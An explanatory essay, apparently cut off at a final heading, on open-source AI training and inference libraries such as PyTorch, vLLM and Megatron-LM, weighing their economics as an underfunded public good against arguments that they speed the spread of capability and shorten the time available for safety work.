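# Open-source training and inference libraries as an unpriced subsidy to AI capability

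## What training and inference libraries do

Shared libraries are the freely licensed programs that developers use to train and run AI models. A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, measures the error in each prediction of the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Inference is the use of the finished model to generate answers to people's questions. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which developers do on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, often thousands at a time. The mathematics fits on a few pages, but keeping thousands of chips busy takes a great deal of code, and most organisations that build models take much of that code from somebody else.

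### One model, layer by layer

Reflection AI, an American start-up, described its own software in detail in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, because it sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Training and deploying Beam involves every layer of the software stack.

The chips are the bottom layer. Beam's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, used 6,144 Nvidia GPUs. A chip is of little use without its maker's toolkit: a compiler, drivers, and basic routines for arithmetic and for passing data between chips. Nvidia's toolkit is CUDA, AMD's is ROCm and Huawei's is CANN. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia owns it and keeps much of its source closed, so it is not a shared library in the strict sense. Nvidia's rivals have an obvious reason to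 share more of their software. Cao (2026), in *Alibaba targets Nvidia's dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack*, reported that Alibaba's chip unit was opening its software to make switching to its chips easier, after similar moves by Huawei and Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese chip maker.

Kernels sit above the toolkit. They are small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Reflection took its kernel for attention (the step in which a model weighs earlier tokens against the current one) from FlashAttention-4, and the team gives saved implementation time as one reason for using open-source kernels. Kernel support also influenced the model's design. Earlier internal versions of Beam used attention blocks of a size for which the team found a correctness fault in FlashAttention-4. A smaller size had wider kernel support and did not reduce quality in the team's experiments,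 so they redesigned the model around it. The choice of kernel can also affect speed. One normalisation kernel, from Nvidia's TransformerEngine library, was occupying processors needed for communication, and replacing it with the equivalent in cuDNN, another Nvidia library, cut the time per training step by 10%.

Researchers describe a model in a training framework such as PyTorch or JAX. They write the forward computation, and the framework calculates the gradients, which measure how much each parameter contributed to the error. A model of Beam's size also needs distributed-training software, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM, Microsoft's DeepSpeed or PyTorch's TorchTitan, to split the model and the data across many chips. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about a terabyte, several times the memory of one GPU. In-house software at AI companies often builds on open-source code.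 Reflection's own framework, Unicron, started as a copy of Megatron-LM and still uses Megatron's distributed optimiser.

After pretraining comes reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts (the rollouts), and training makes the successful ones more likely. Reflection ran this phase for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs and generated over 100 million rollouts. For every GPU updating the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 were producing rollouts, so most of the hardware in this phase of training was doing inference, using the open inference engine SGLang. Other shared software covers the whole loop. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Conference North America 2026* (2026) describes TitanRL, which keeps one implementation of the model across pretraining, reinforcement learning and rollout generation. According to the foundation's *Driving the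 Future of Open Source AI*, several recent models from large companies, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, were built partly with Ray, a general tool for coordinating work across machines.

The last layer is the inference engine, which runs the trained model for many users at once. It also manages the KV cache, the stored attention data that lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole conversation. The main open engines for data centres are vLLM and SGLang, while llama.cpp runs models on laptops and single machines. When the PyTorch Foundation announced that it was adopting vLLM, it said the engine supported more than 100 model architectures and chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel.

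| Layer | Examples | What a developer would otherwise write by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor toolkit | CUDA, ROCm, CANN | A compiler and drivers that turn ordinary code into instructions for one make of chip |
| Kernels | FlashAttention, FlashInfer | A separately tuned program for each operation, and a new one for each generation of chips |
| Training framework | PyTorch, JAX | The derivative of every operation in the model |
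| Distributed training | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, TorchTitan | The plan for splitting a model over thousands of chips, and the messages that keep the parts in step |
| Reinforcement learning | TitanRL, Ray | The loop that collects rollouts, scores them and sends new parameters back to the generating chips |
| Inference engine | vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp | A server that groups users' requests and shares out memory among them |

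Reflection's engineers still had to write their own scheduler for sharing GPUs, a separate service that supplies disposable, isolated environments for the model's reinforcement-learning tasks, and software for restarting after faults, which the pretraining run had to do 103 times.

### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful model computation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it as the model's observed operations per second divided by the peak of all the chips together. For training, the numerator has a handy approximation. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) explains, and computing the gradients takes about twice as many again. With *N* parameters in use per token, that makes 6*N*:

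$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{6N \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}$$

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second for the Nvidia H100. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 42 billion operations per token. If a single H100 processes 10,000 tokens a second, it performs 420 trillion useful operations a second, a utilisation of about 42%. Better kernels that raised the rate to 12,000 tokens a second would lift utilisation to 51% and cut the cost of the run by a sixth.

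Beam's pretraining ran at 21% of the chips' peak speed when steady, and at 18% on average once the slow periods after restarts are counted. Neither figure includes time when no useful training happened. Beam's published totals allow a rough estimate for the whole 21.9 days. Training on 23.8 trillion tokens, at 6 × 23.4 billion operations per token, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In that time, 6,144 chips at 2,250 trillion operations per second each could in principle have done 2.6 × 10²⁵. The run therefore averaged about 13% of peak speed, and at full peak speed it would have taken less than three days.

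The 21% figure depends on the model's design and the formula used, so it is not a reliable measure of the software's quality. Models with many experts spend more of their time moving data than simpler ones do. In a later phase with very long texts, Beam's figure fell to 7.7%. Part of that fall is probably an artefact, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which grows with the length of the text. Comparisons are safest between two versions of the software running the same model on the same chips.

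### What the licence gives away

Most shared libraries carry a permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0. Anyone may copy the code, run it, change it and sell products that contain it, without paying or even telling the authors. The main condition is that they keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copy they pass on. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed, and it gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source on the same terms. Megatron-LM's licence is permissive, so a company can improve the library for two years and publish nothing. Permissive licences also don't distinguish between users by country, purpose or safety record.

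Open libraries and open-weight models are different things, although the phrase "open-source AI" often covers both. An open-weight model is a finished product whose developer has paid for the training and lets others download the parameters. A library contains no trained capability, but it lowers the cost of making or running any model, including those whose weights are never released. The two still depend on each other. Downloaded weights can't be used without an inference engine to run them, and the vLLM project now aims to support major open-weight models on the day they come out. An open-weight model need not be trained entirely with open libraries. Reflection released the weights of Beam, which it trained partly with shared code and partly with its own.

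### An unpriced subsidy

Economists mostly use "subsidy" for a payment by government. "Capability subsidy" is a looser term for the money, computing or time a developer saves by using shared libraries without paying their makers. It is unpriced for three reasons. An extra copy of a library costs nothing to produce, so one developer's use leaves no less for the next. Users do not pay the people who wrote the code. And no price reflects how the resulting AI benefits or harms third parties.

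Economists call effects of that last kind spillovers, and they can be beneficial or harmful. An inference engine that makes models cheaper to run may let a university group study a model it could not otherwise afford to run, and may equally help a careless company deploy a dangerous one. The engine's developers neither collect from the university nor pay for the company's accidents. In an ordinary market the price would at least cover the cost of production, but the engine is free regardless of what it cost to write or what follows from its use.

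The size of the subsidy depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million on computing at 40% utilisation with shared kernels. With its own kernels it would reach only 20%, so the same training run would cost $20 million and the subsidy would be $10 million. But if the start-up could buy or write an equally good substitute for $2 million, the subsidy would be only $2 million. The cost of engineers' time spent adopting the free code reduces the subsidy further. Likewise, a contribution to a shared library has little counterfactual effect if somebody else would have written the same code a month later.

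Follower lag is how long a given follower takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier, meaning the best model anywhere, has reached it. If the leading laboratory's model first passes a test in January and a follower's passes it in October, the lag is nine months. Shared libraries may or may not shorten the lag. If they bring both dates forward by three months, AI progress has sped up but the lag is still nine months. The lag shrinks only when followers gain more time than leaders, as one might expect if leaders could afford to write their own software and followers could not.

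### From Theano to DeepInfer

The stack developed in little more than fifteen years. Theano, from the University of Montreal, was an early library that took a mathematical expression, derived its gradients and generated GPU code for it. Google began TensorFlow in 2011 for its own research and products and released it in 2015. Facebook's AI researchers followed with PyTorch in 2016, and the company, by then renamed Meta, gave the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2022 (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, 2024). Google's JAX appeared in 2018. As models outgrew single machines, Nvidia published Megatron-LM in 2019 and Microsoft published DeepSpeed in 2020. FlashAttention came out of academic research in 2022. In 2023, as ChatGPT drew millions of users and Meta's LLaMA weights circulated, vLLM came out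 of the University of California, Berkeley, and the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp.

The PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that received PyTorch, began to take in other projects in April 2025 and now hosts six: PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray, the kernel language Helion and the file format Safetensors. Chinese developers have also become major suppliers of these libraries. In October 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Huawei released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). Later that month DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the engine behind its own large-scale services, and on 1 December it opened the production code for Ascend. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes an analyst who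 expects that smaller teams will no longer have to start from scratch on those chips.

An open-source inference engine can be nearly as fast as a company's private one. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports that vLLM's token generation speed was within 6% of DeepInfer's for one DeepSeek model on Nvidia hardware, even though DeepSeek had built DeepInfer specifically for that model. The comparison covers only that model, and Simpson was writing for the foundation that hosts vLLM.

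### Which engines people use

Evidence on adoption is thin because companies rarely publish what they run. The most systematic study, *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, August 2026), searched GitHub, the main public host for code, for Python files that import one of five serving frameworks. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the study split the search for each framework into about a thousand narrow bands of file size. It then dropped repositories with few stars and forks (GitHub's rough measures of popularity), no activity in the previous year, a single contributor or fewer than 100 commits.

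| Framework | Repositories kept | Repositories first found |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1,821 | 7,057 |
| SGLang | 54 | 315 |
| FlashInfer | 52 | 371 |
| LMDeploy | 45 | 463 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 15 | 70 |

vLLM's lead is too large to be an accident of sampling, though its exact size deserves less trust. The search misses anyone who starts an engine as a separate server and sends it requests over the network, which requires no import. llama.cpp, written mainly in C++, is not among the five. The small counts are shaky too: a later breakdown by topic in the same study puts 121 SGLang repositories under one heading, more than twice the supposed total. Above all, a repository is not a unit of computing. Reflection's use of SGLang for 100 million rollouts would add one to the count if its code were public, and nothing if it were not. Majidi and colleagues have measured what open-source programmers reach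 for, which is some guide to where a contribution would find users but a poor one to where the computing goes.

### Four views of the libraries

People who accept all of this still disagree about why it matters. Some see the libraries as a public good that everybody uses and too few people pay to maintain. Others see them as a hazard, because cheaper training and inference bring powerful AI sooner and to more developers, and leave less time to make it safe. Still others argue that chip makers and cloud companies already pay for the libraries, because free software increases demand for the hardware they sell. Sceptics think the libraries matter little compared with access to chips and the know-how of experienced researchers.

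Whether the libraries are underfunded or already paid for depends on what would go unwritten without outside contributors. How much they matter depends on how much computing they save compared with what a capable developer could achieve alone. The concern that they help followers catch up sooner assumes that followers gain more from them than frontier developers do. A safety-minded organisation should help if the work it could add would do more for safety than for capability.

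## The case that the libraries are an underfunded public good

In economics, a "public good" is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot withhold from people who do not pay. Street lighting is a textbook example. People who call the shared libraries a public good believe that AI developers take far more from the software than they give back, and that it would be worth paying for more of it and for better maintenance.

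Mozilla makes a popular version of this case. When it launched its first report on open-source AI in July 2026, it put open models at roughly a third of AI usage but only 4% of revenue, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, called for investment in the infrastructure and tooling around them. The September edition, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), attributes developers' trouble in putting open models into production to weak tooling rather than weak models. The revenue figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns models, not libraries, and any product that undercuts its rivals will have a smaller share of revenue than of usage. The usage share is also uncertain, because the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes 20%, by volume of tokens, from Mozilla's research.

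Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If Open Source Is to Win, It Must Go Public*, are more worried about models than about libraries. They think open source worked well for earlier kinds of software, and count PyTorch and Megatron-LM among its successes. But a large model also needs data, computing power and a team to run it, which volunteers can't supply. Companies that sell closed models also absorb much of what volunteers do produce, including tools and evaluations.

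EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, acts on similar beliefs. It publishes GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, and the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing them. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's stated motives as transparency, academic freedom and public benefit. The PyTorch Foundation puts more emphasis on neutrality. PyTorch's *vLLM* presents the vLLM inference engine as a community project on which model developers, chip makers and infrastructure companies work together.

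### Why users pay too little

Suppose a year of one engineer's work on an inference engine costs $300,000 and saves each of 100 companies $20,000. The work is worth $2 million to the companies together, but none will spend $300,000 to save $20,000. Each also does better if another company pays, because the improved engine is free to all of them no matter who funds it. Charging for the engine would raise money, but it would also put off some users, even though serving them costs nothing.

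In general, if *b*ᵢ is the benefit to company *i* and *c* is the cost, the work is worth doing when

$$\sum_i b_i > c$$

A company acting alone will do the work only if its own benefit is greater than the cost, *c*. Work tends to go undone when its total benefit to the group is greater than *c* but no single member's benefit is.

AI computing is unusually concentrated, which weakens the argument that the libraries are underfunded. A company that spends $1 billion a year on inference gains $10 million from a 1% saving, so it would pay an engineer to do the work even if no one else contributed. It also has some reason to publish the result, because it would have to refit private changes to every new version of the library. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, which maintained an average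 of 86 private versions, each taking about 60 hours of work per release. Respondents put the benefits of contributing at 2.5 times the cost, though these figures are self-reported and the foundation has an interest in encouraging contributions.

If big users pay for what they need, the shortage should show up in work that helps everybody a little, such as security review, documentation and support for unusual hardware. Maintainers' time is also scarce. A million people can run the same engine without getting in each other's way, but each bug report a maintainer reads leaves less time for the others.

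The libraries also don't fully fit the textbook definition of a public good, because copyright would let their developers charge for them. The developers gave up that power when they chose a permissive licence.

### Replacement cost and value in use

Attempts to price free software measure two things: what it would cost to write the code again (replacement cost) and what users would lose without it (value in use). Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School estimated both in 2024 for widely used open-source software of every kind, in research sponsored by the Linux Foundation. *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) explains that they put the cost of rewriting it all once at $4.15 billion. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of firms using it, as if every firm had to write its own copy, and arrived at $8.8 trillion. Other assumptions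 gave values from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The estimates range from billions to trillions of dollars because the higher ones assume that firms would write the same programs thousands of times over. Whitacre objects that if free software vanished, somebody would write each package once and sell it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou tried that assumption in an appendix and got $177 million. That figure is also hard to believe, because sellers would need to recover at least the cost of writing the software once, which is more than twenty times as much. The right figure for an AI library, like the capability subsidy itself, depends on what each user would do without the library.

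These totals don't measure how much another million dollars of funding would achieve. The effect could be small even for a library worth billions if companies already pay for the most important work.

### The Linux Foundation's estimates

The Linux Foundation publishes an estimated replacement cost for each of the main AI libraries on a public dashboard. In January 2026, its *PyTorch Foundation* page showed $117 million for PyTorch, $24 million for vLLM and $9.2 million for DeepSpeed. The foundation probably derives these estimates from the amount of code.

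Licquia and McPherson (2015), in *A $5 Billion Value*, set out the method that the foundation used a decade ago. They counted the lines of code in each project and applied a standard formula called COCOMO, which converts thousands of lines (*L*) into months of one person's work:

$$\text{person-months} = 2.4 \times L^{1.05}$$

The exponent on program size is slightly above one because bigger programs take more coordination. Licquia and McPherson priced a year of a programmer's time at $137,489, based on the median US salary plus overheads. By this estimate, a million-line library would take 3,390 person-months, or about 283 person-years, and cost about $39 million.

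The wage assumption alone makes a large difference. Open Hub's *Estimated Cost*, which uses the same formula, gives 167 person-years and $9.2 million for Git, the program most developers use to track code changes. At Licquia and McPherson's labour cost, those 167 years would cost $23 million. Open Hub also warns that COCOMO was designed for large institutional projects, which are often a poor comparison for open-source ones.

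The dashboard's later figures, from the Linux Foundation's *Deep Learning Tools* in April and *vLLM* in October, show how far off such estimates can be.

| Library | What it does | Estimated cost | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rocMLIR | Compiles kernels for AMD chips | $834 million | April |
| PyTorch | Training framework | $117 million | January |
| vLLM | Inference engine | $24 million | January |
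| vLLM | Inference engine | $100 million | April |
| vLLM | Inference engine | $194 million | October |
| DeepSpeed | Distributed training | $9.2 million | January |
| FlashAttention | Attention kernels | $3.1 million | April |
| bitsandbytes | Stores a model's numbers in less memory | $0.9 million | April |

Few engineers would rank the libraries in this order of importance. rocMLIR probably comes first because its repository includes a copy of LLVM, a huge general-purpose compiler project, and Open Hub notes that including outside code like this inflates an estimate. FlashAttention comes near the bottom because a good kernel is short. Licquia and McPherson concede that some of the most valuable code is valuable because it is small and efficient.

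vLLM's estimate rose eightfold in nine months. Under COCOMO that would take about seven times as much code, so a change in what the dashboard counts is a likelier explanation than new writing.

The formula understates what the libraries have cost so far because it ignores the labour of deleting and rewriting code and of trying approaches that fail. It also assumes that people write the code. Tan and colleagues report that AI coding agents substantially speed up small open-source projects, so rewriting a library today may cost much less than the formula's estimate, though testing the result on thousands of chips would still be expensive.

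### How shared software shapes research

The amount of code in a library doesn't indicate how much it changes what researchers attempt. Langenkamp and Yue (2022) investigated this influence in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* by interviewing 23 people, most of them machine-learning practitioners. In a summary of the work, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report that every practitioner considered open-source tools crucial to their workflow.

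The clearest effect was standardisation. Several frameworks had large followings in 2016, but by 2022 all the participants used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. The libraries also made experiments quicker and let researchers think of some they couldn't have imagined before. TensorFlow originally required researchers to define a model as a fixed graph before running it. PyTorch let them write it as ordinary step-by-step code, which suited designs such as the Tree-LSTM, a network whose shape changes with the grammar of each sentence. Communities also formed around the libraries, and their users answered each other's questions. Some users became contributors, and a few of them then got jobs with the companies behind the projects.

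Interviews can show that people value a tool, but not how much slower the field would have progressed without it. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also doubt that anyone can model software as a separate input to AI progress, alongside chips and data. A framework depends on a compiler, which depends on a particular make of chip, so improving one may achieve nothing until another is improved.

Critics of standardisation fear that one dominant set of tools narrows research. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Several described what the paper calls a "software lottery", after Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which ideas succeed partly because they suit the available chips. One participant said that "things that software makes easy,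 people are going to do". Popular tools act as implicit funding for projects that fit them and make other projects comparatively harder to pursue.

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of automated planning, a branch of AI that uses explicit rules to search for sequences of actions. Its leading open tool, FastDownward, was awkward to install, and users who got stuck usually had to ask on a specialist forum. PyTorch, by contrast, had full-time engineers, and its users could solve most problems with a web search.

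Many of Gururaja and colleagues' own interviewees described benefits from shared tools. One recalled spending about 90% of the time reimplementing other people's papers before shared code became common. Others had seen the time new students needed to get started fall from six months to a few weeks, and most thought common tools had made results easier to reproduce. Shared tools can also spread errors. One participant had used a popular evaluation script whose hidden assumption about its input greatly inflated the scores on a well-known dataset.

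Deep learning's results since 2022 make it unlikely that convenient software is the main reason it leads other approaches. But the lottery still operates within deep learning. Reflection AI redesigned Beam to suit existing kernels, and a smaller team would have had even less choice. This gives funders a reason to support some tools outside the dominant stack, but only a weak reason to stop maintaining PyTorch, since researchers who had to write everything themselves would try fewer ideas of any kind.

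### What thin maintenance costs

It is hard to tell whether a busy project is short of maintainers. For one period of activity, Ecosyste.ms' *vLLM* counts 15 active maintainers and gives 69 days as the time to close an issue. It lists 281 new issues (bug reports and requests) against 125 closed, and 293 new proposed code changes against 181 merged or rejected. At that rate, the backlog would keep growing.

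The Linux Foundation's assessment is much more positive. In October 2026 its dashboard listed vLLM with a health score of 80 out of 100, a median response time of three days, and 952 maintainers with the right to merge changes. It is hard to believe that 952 people regularly review code for one project, and an issue that gets a quick first response can still take a long time to resolve. But a backlog does not prove neglect either, because a popular project will attract more requests than anyone should grant.

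Donations are a poor measure of vLLM's real resources. By June 2026 the project had raised $308,033 through its *vLLM* page on the donation site Open Collective, most of it in three gifts of $100,000. The page listed an annual budget of $22,609, which would not pay one engineer, yet two-thirds of the money was still unspent. The project evidently relies on the work of people who are employed by others.

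Open-source libraries are exposed to decisions by their contributors' employers. *Open Source Under Attack* (All Things Open, 2025) reports that layoffs at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft took contributors away from open-source projects and left more work for the remaining maintainers. Losing a few people can matter a great deal. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024) reports a finding by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou that about 3,000 programmers had created over 93% of the replacement value of the software studied.

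Neglect could do the most harm to security. *LFX Insights* (2025), from CNCF, a sister body of the PyTorch Foundation, cites the attempted XZ backdoor among its warnings about fragile dependencies. XZ is a small compression library found on most Linux systems. An attacker spent years winning the trust of its overstretched maintainer and became a maintainer too. In 2024 the attacker slipped in code that would have given access to a vast number of servers, but a Microsoft engineer noticed it by chance.

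AI libraries have had security failures. In November 2025 the security company Oligo described ShadowMQ, an unsafe way of receiving data that spread when programmers copied code between inference projects. It appeared in software from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM and SGLang, and could have let an attacker who reached an affected server take control of it. In March 2024 Oligo had reported the ShadowRay attacks, in which attackers spent months taking over Ray clusters that their operators had left open to the internet. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and to steal passwords and company data. Ray did not check who was submitting work by default. Its developers at Anyscale considered this a design choice because they expected users to run Ray inside a protected network.

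XZ is a clear example of an underfunded public good, but the AI cases are weaker examples. Anyscale had plenty of investors' money, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft could easily have paid for a security review. ShadowMQ more likely happened because each team trusted the code it took from another and nobody was responsible for checking the copies. A review would have helped every engine, but each company was paying for features in its own. More money would fix this only if someone spent it on such a review.

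### Who gains from free software

Measured in dollars, the libraries mainly benefit companies that own many chips, since the software is useless without chips to run it on. A 10% saving is worth $100 million to a company that spends $1 billion on computing, but only $10,000 to a laboratory that spends $100,000.

Tan and colleagues raise a similar problem about frontier models. Because a model needs computing power and energy to be useful, they class it as an "impure public good" or a club good, which members share freely but outsiders can't access. They compare it to a library with free books but a catalogue so vast that readers have to hire a private guide. They also accept that Meta and similar companies would benefit if governments paid for open-source inference.

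The main reply is that an organization can save a lot by using free software without depending on it heavily. The company with the $1 billion budget could write its own engine if the shared one disappeared, and would keep part of its $100 million saving. The laboratory could not, and without free software it might do no work of this kind at all. Tan and colleagues would address the remaining inequality by giving more people access to computing, which seems better than withholding the software from everybody.

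### Proposals for public funding

Tan and colleagues want governments to fund inference, deployment, data and the later stages of training, and to have publicly accountable institutions host the results. Some of this already exists. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility uses donated computing to offer free access to public models such as Switzerland's Apertus. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers examine the internals of open-weight models without owning the hardware. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has received more than 10 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers, although Tan and colleagues admit that Europe's public models are still unremarkable in quality.

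Tan and colleagues defend public technology projects against their reputation for waste and for capture by the firms they deal with. They argue that governments also produced GPS and the internet, and could better direct the money they already spend on AI. Their examples mostly concern computing and models. They mention support for libraries only in passing, such as when US national laboratories that use GPT-NeoX gave EleutherAI some help with it.

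*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) comes closer to addressing what the libraries lack by recommending that European investment cover the people and institutions that govern and maintain open-source AI. It also recommends safeguards to keep publicly funded projects serving the public if a company buys or restructures them.

Maintaining the libraries would cost little compared with the computing. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, OpenEuroLLM's allocation is worth about $20 million, enough to employ 40 engineers for a year at $500,000 each. Large users already have good reason to pay for most of the work of making vLLM faster on Nvidia's newest chips, so these engineers would add more by reviewing the code that inference engines copy from one another.

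## The case that the libraries reduce the time available for safety

The argument for funding the libraries adds up what their users would save. It leaves out everybody else, including people whom the resulting AI systems might hurt. If *h* is the expected harm to them, the work is worth doing only when

$$\sum_i b_i > c + h$$

In the earlier example, a year of an engineer's time cost $300,000 and saved 100 companies a total of $2 million. Suppose the improvement also raised the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. The expected harm would be $10 million, which is more than the work saved, so the world would be better off without it. If the increase were one in a billion, the expected harm would be $10,000 and would hardly matter. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and neither the users nor the maintainers would have to pay for the expected harm.

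People who think the harm is large give three reasons. Cheaper training lets more developers build dangerous models. Efficient inference engines let anyone run a downloaded model without its developer's safeguards. And if free software helps followers catch up, the leading developer has less time to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it.

### More developers who can train dangerous models

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They treat a model's performance, *p*, as depending on the money invested in computing, *i*:

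$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into arithmetic operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. A library that raises utilisation improves *f*ₕ, much as a cheaper chip would, because each dollar then buys more useful operations.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such improvements, adapting an idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys a better model. A start-up may now be able to match last year's best model, but a company with the same software and a hundred times the budget will also have moved ahead. If everyone gets the same improvements, the biggest spenders stay in front, so they discover new capabilities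 first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach the same capabilities later.

Defenders of the libraries can therefore reply that the leaders use them too. This is a good answer to the fear that careless followers will overtake the leader, but a weaker one where the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. If a model above some level can help design a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere does not make it harmless. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before others use weaker models to exploit them. They doubt this would work in fields that favour the attacker, such as biotechnology, where even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

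Wider access also makes it harder to stop AI development. If the leading companies agreed to pause because their models had become too dangerous, the pause would probably work only while few others could build such models. The longer it lasted, the more developers would be able to build them with the help of the libraries.

The libraries' direct contribution to AI progress is probably modest compared with that of new algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, doubling a training run's utilisation equals only about eight months of that progress. The doubling is also hard to repeat, since a run at 40% utilisation could gain at most another factor of 2.5 on the same chips. But the libraries also help new algorithms spread. Once someone adds a technique to a popular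 training framework, thousands of developers can use it without working out the details from a paper.

### Running a model without safeguards

A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. The weights of even the largest open models fit on a portable drive, and nobody can recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, because policing every small group of chips that could run one would be far harder.

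A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests and cut off customers who misuse it, but someone who downloads the weights can run them in vLLM or llama.cpp without a filter. In *Should people build productizations of open source AI models*, a developer recalls building an unfiltered service in 2021. Users of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure service, were angry that it had begun to ban people for explicit content, and asked the developer's start-up for an alternative. The start-up, which was almost out of money, built an interface to one of EleutherAI's open models and encrypted what users wrote. The service did better than anything else the founders had tried. By April 2022 the developer no longer saw AI development as "neutral tech research" but as "the worst thing you could possibly be doing".

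A faster inference engine worsens some kinds of misuse more than others. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only a few thousand words and can leave slow software running overnight, so vLLM's main strength, serving many requests at once, adds little to that danger. It matters more to someone who wants thousands of copies of a model to break into computer networks or write personalised scam messages, because halving the cost of each token doubles the number the attacker can buy. Barnett's greatest worry about inference is a model that can do AI research, since it could make rapid algorithmic progress without a large training run. An efficient engine would speed up that research too.

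Still, the developer who releases the weights makes the more important decision, because the engine has nothing dangerous to run until the weights are available, and people could run them with slower code if no efficient engine existed.

### Why a shorter lead might matter

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what happens if developers release their source code and publish their algorithms. He expects a little more openness to speed up AI only modestly, and worries more about competition. If all developers have the same code and algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and the race to build the most advanced AI becomes closer.

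A close race makes it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Bostrom imagines that a method of controlling an advanced AI takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead has time for this, but one with a month's lead may lose the race to somebody less careful. Precautions that make an AI less useful, such as a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, carry the same risk.

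*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled a similar concern mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

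Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap between the best two, Δ. The leader's safety level is

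$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its AI would then work safely with about that probability. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting corners as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or equivalently, *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the second team a reason to race.

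Extra competitors raise the chance of disaster, because the best two of many teams are usually closer together than the best two of a few. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five.

### A six-month lead that falls to five

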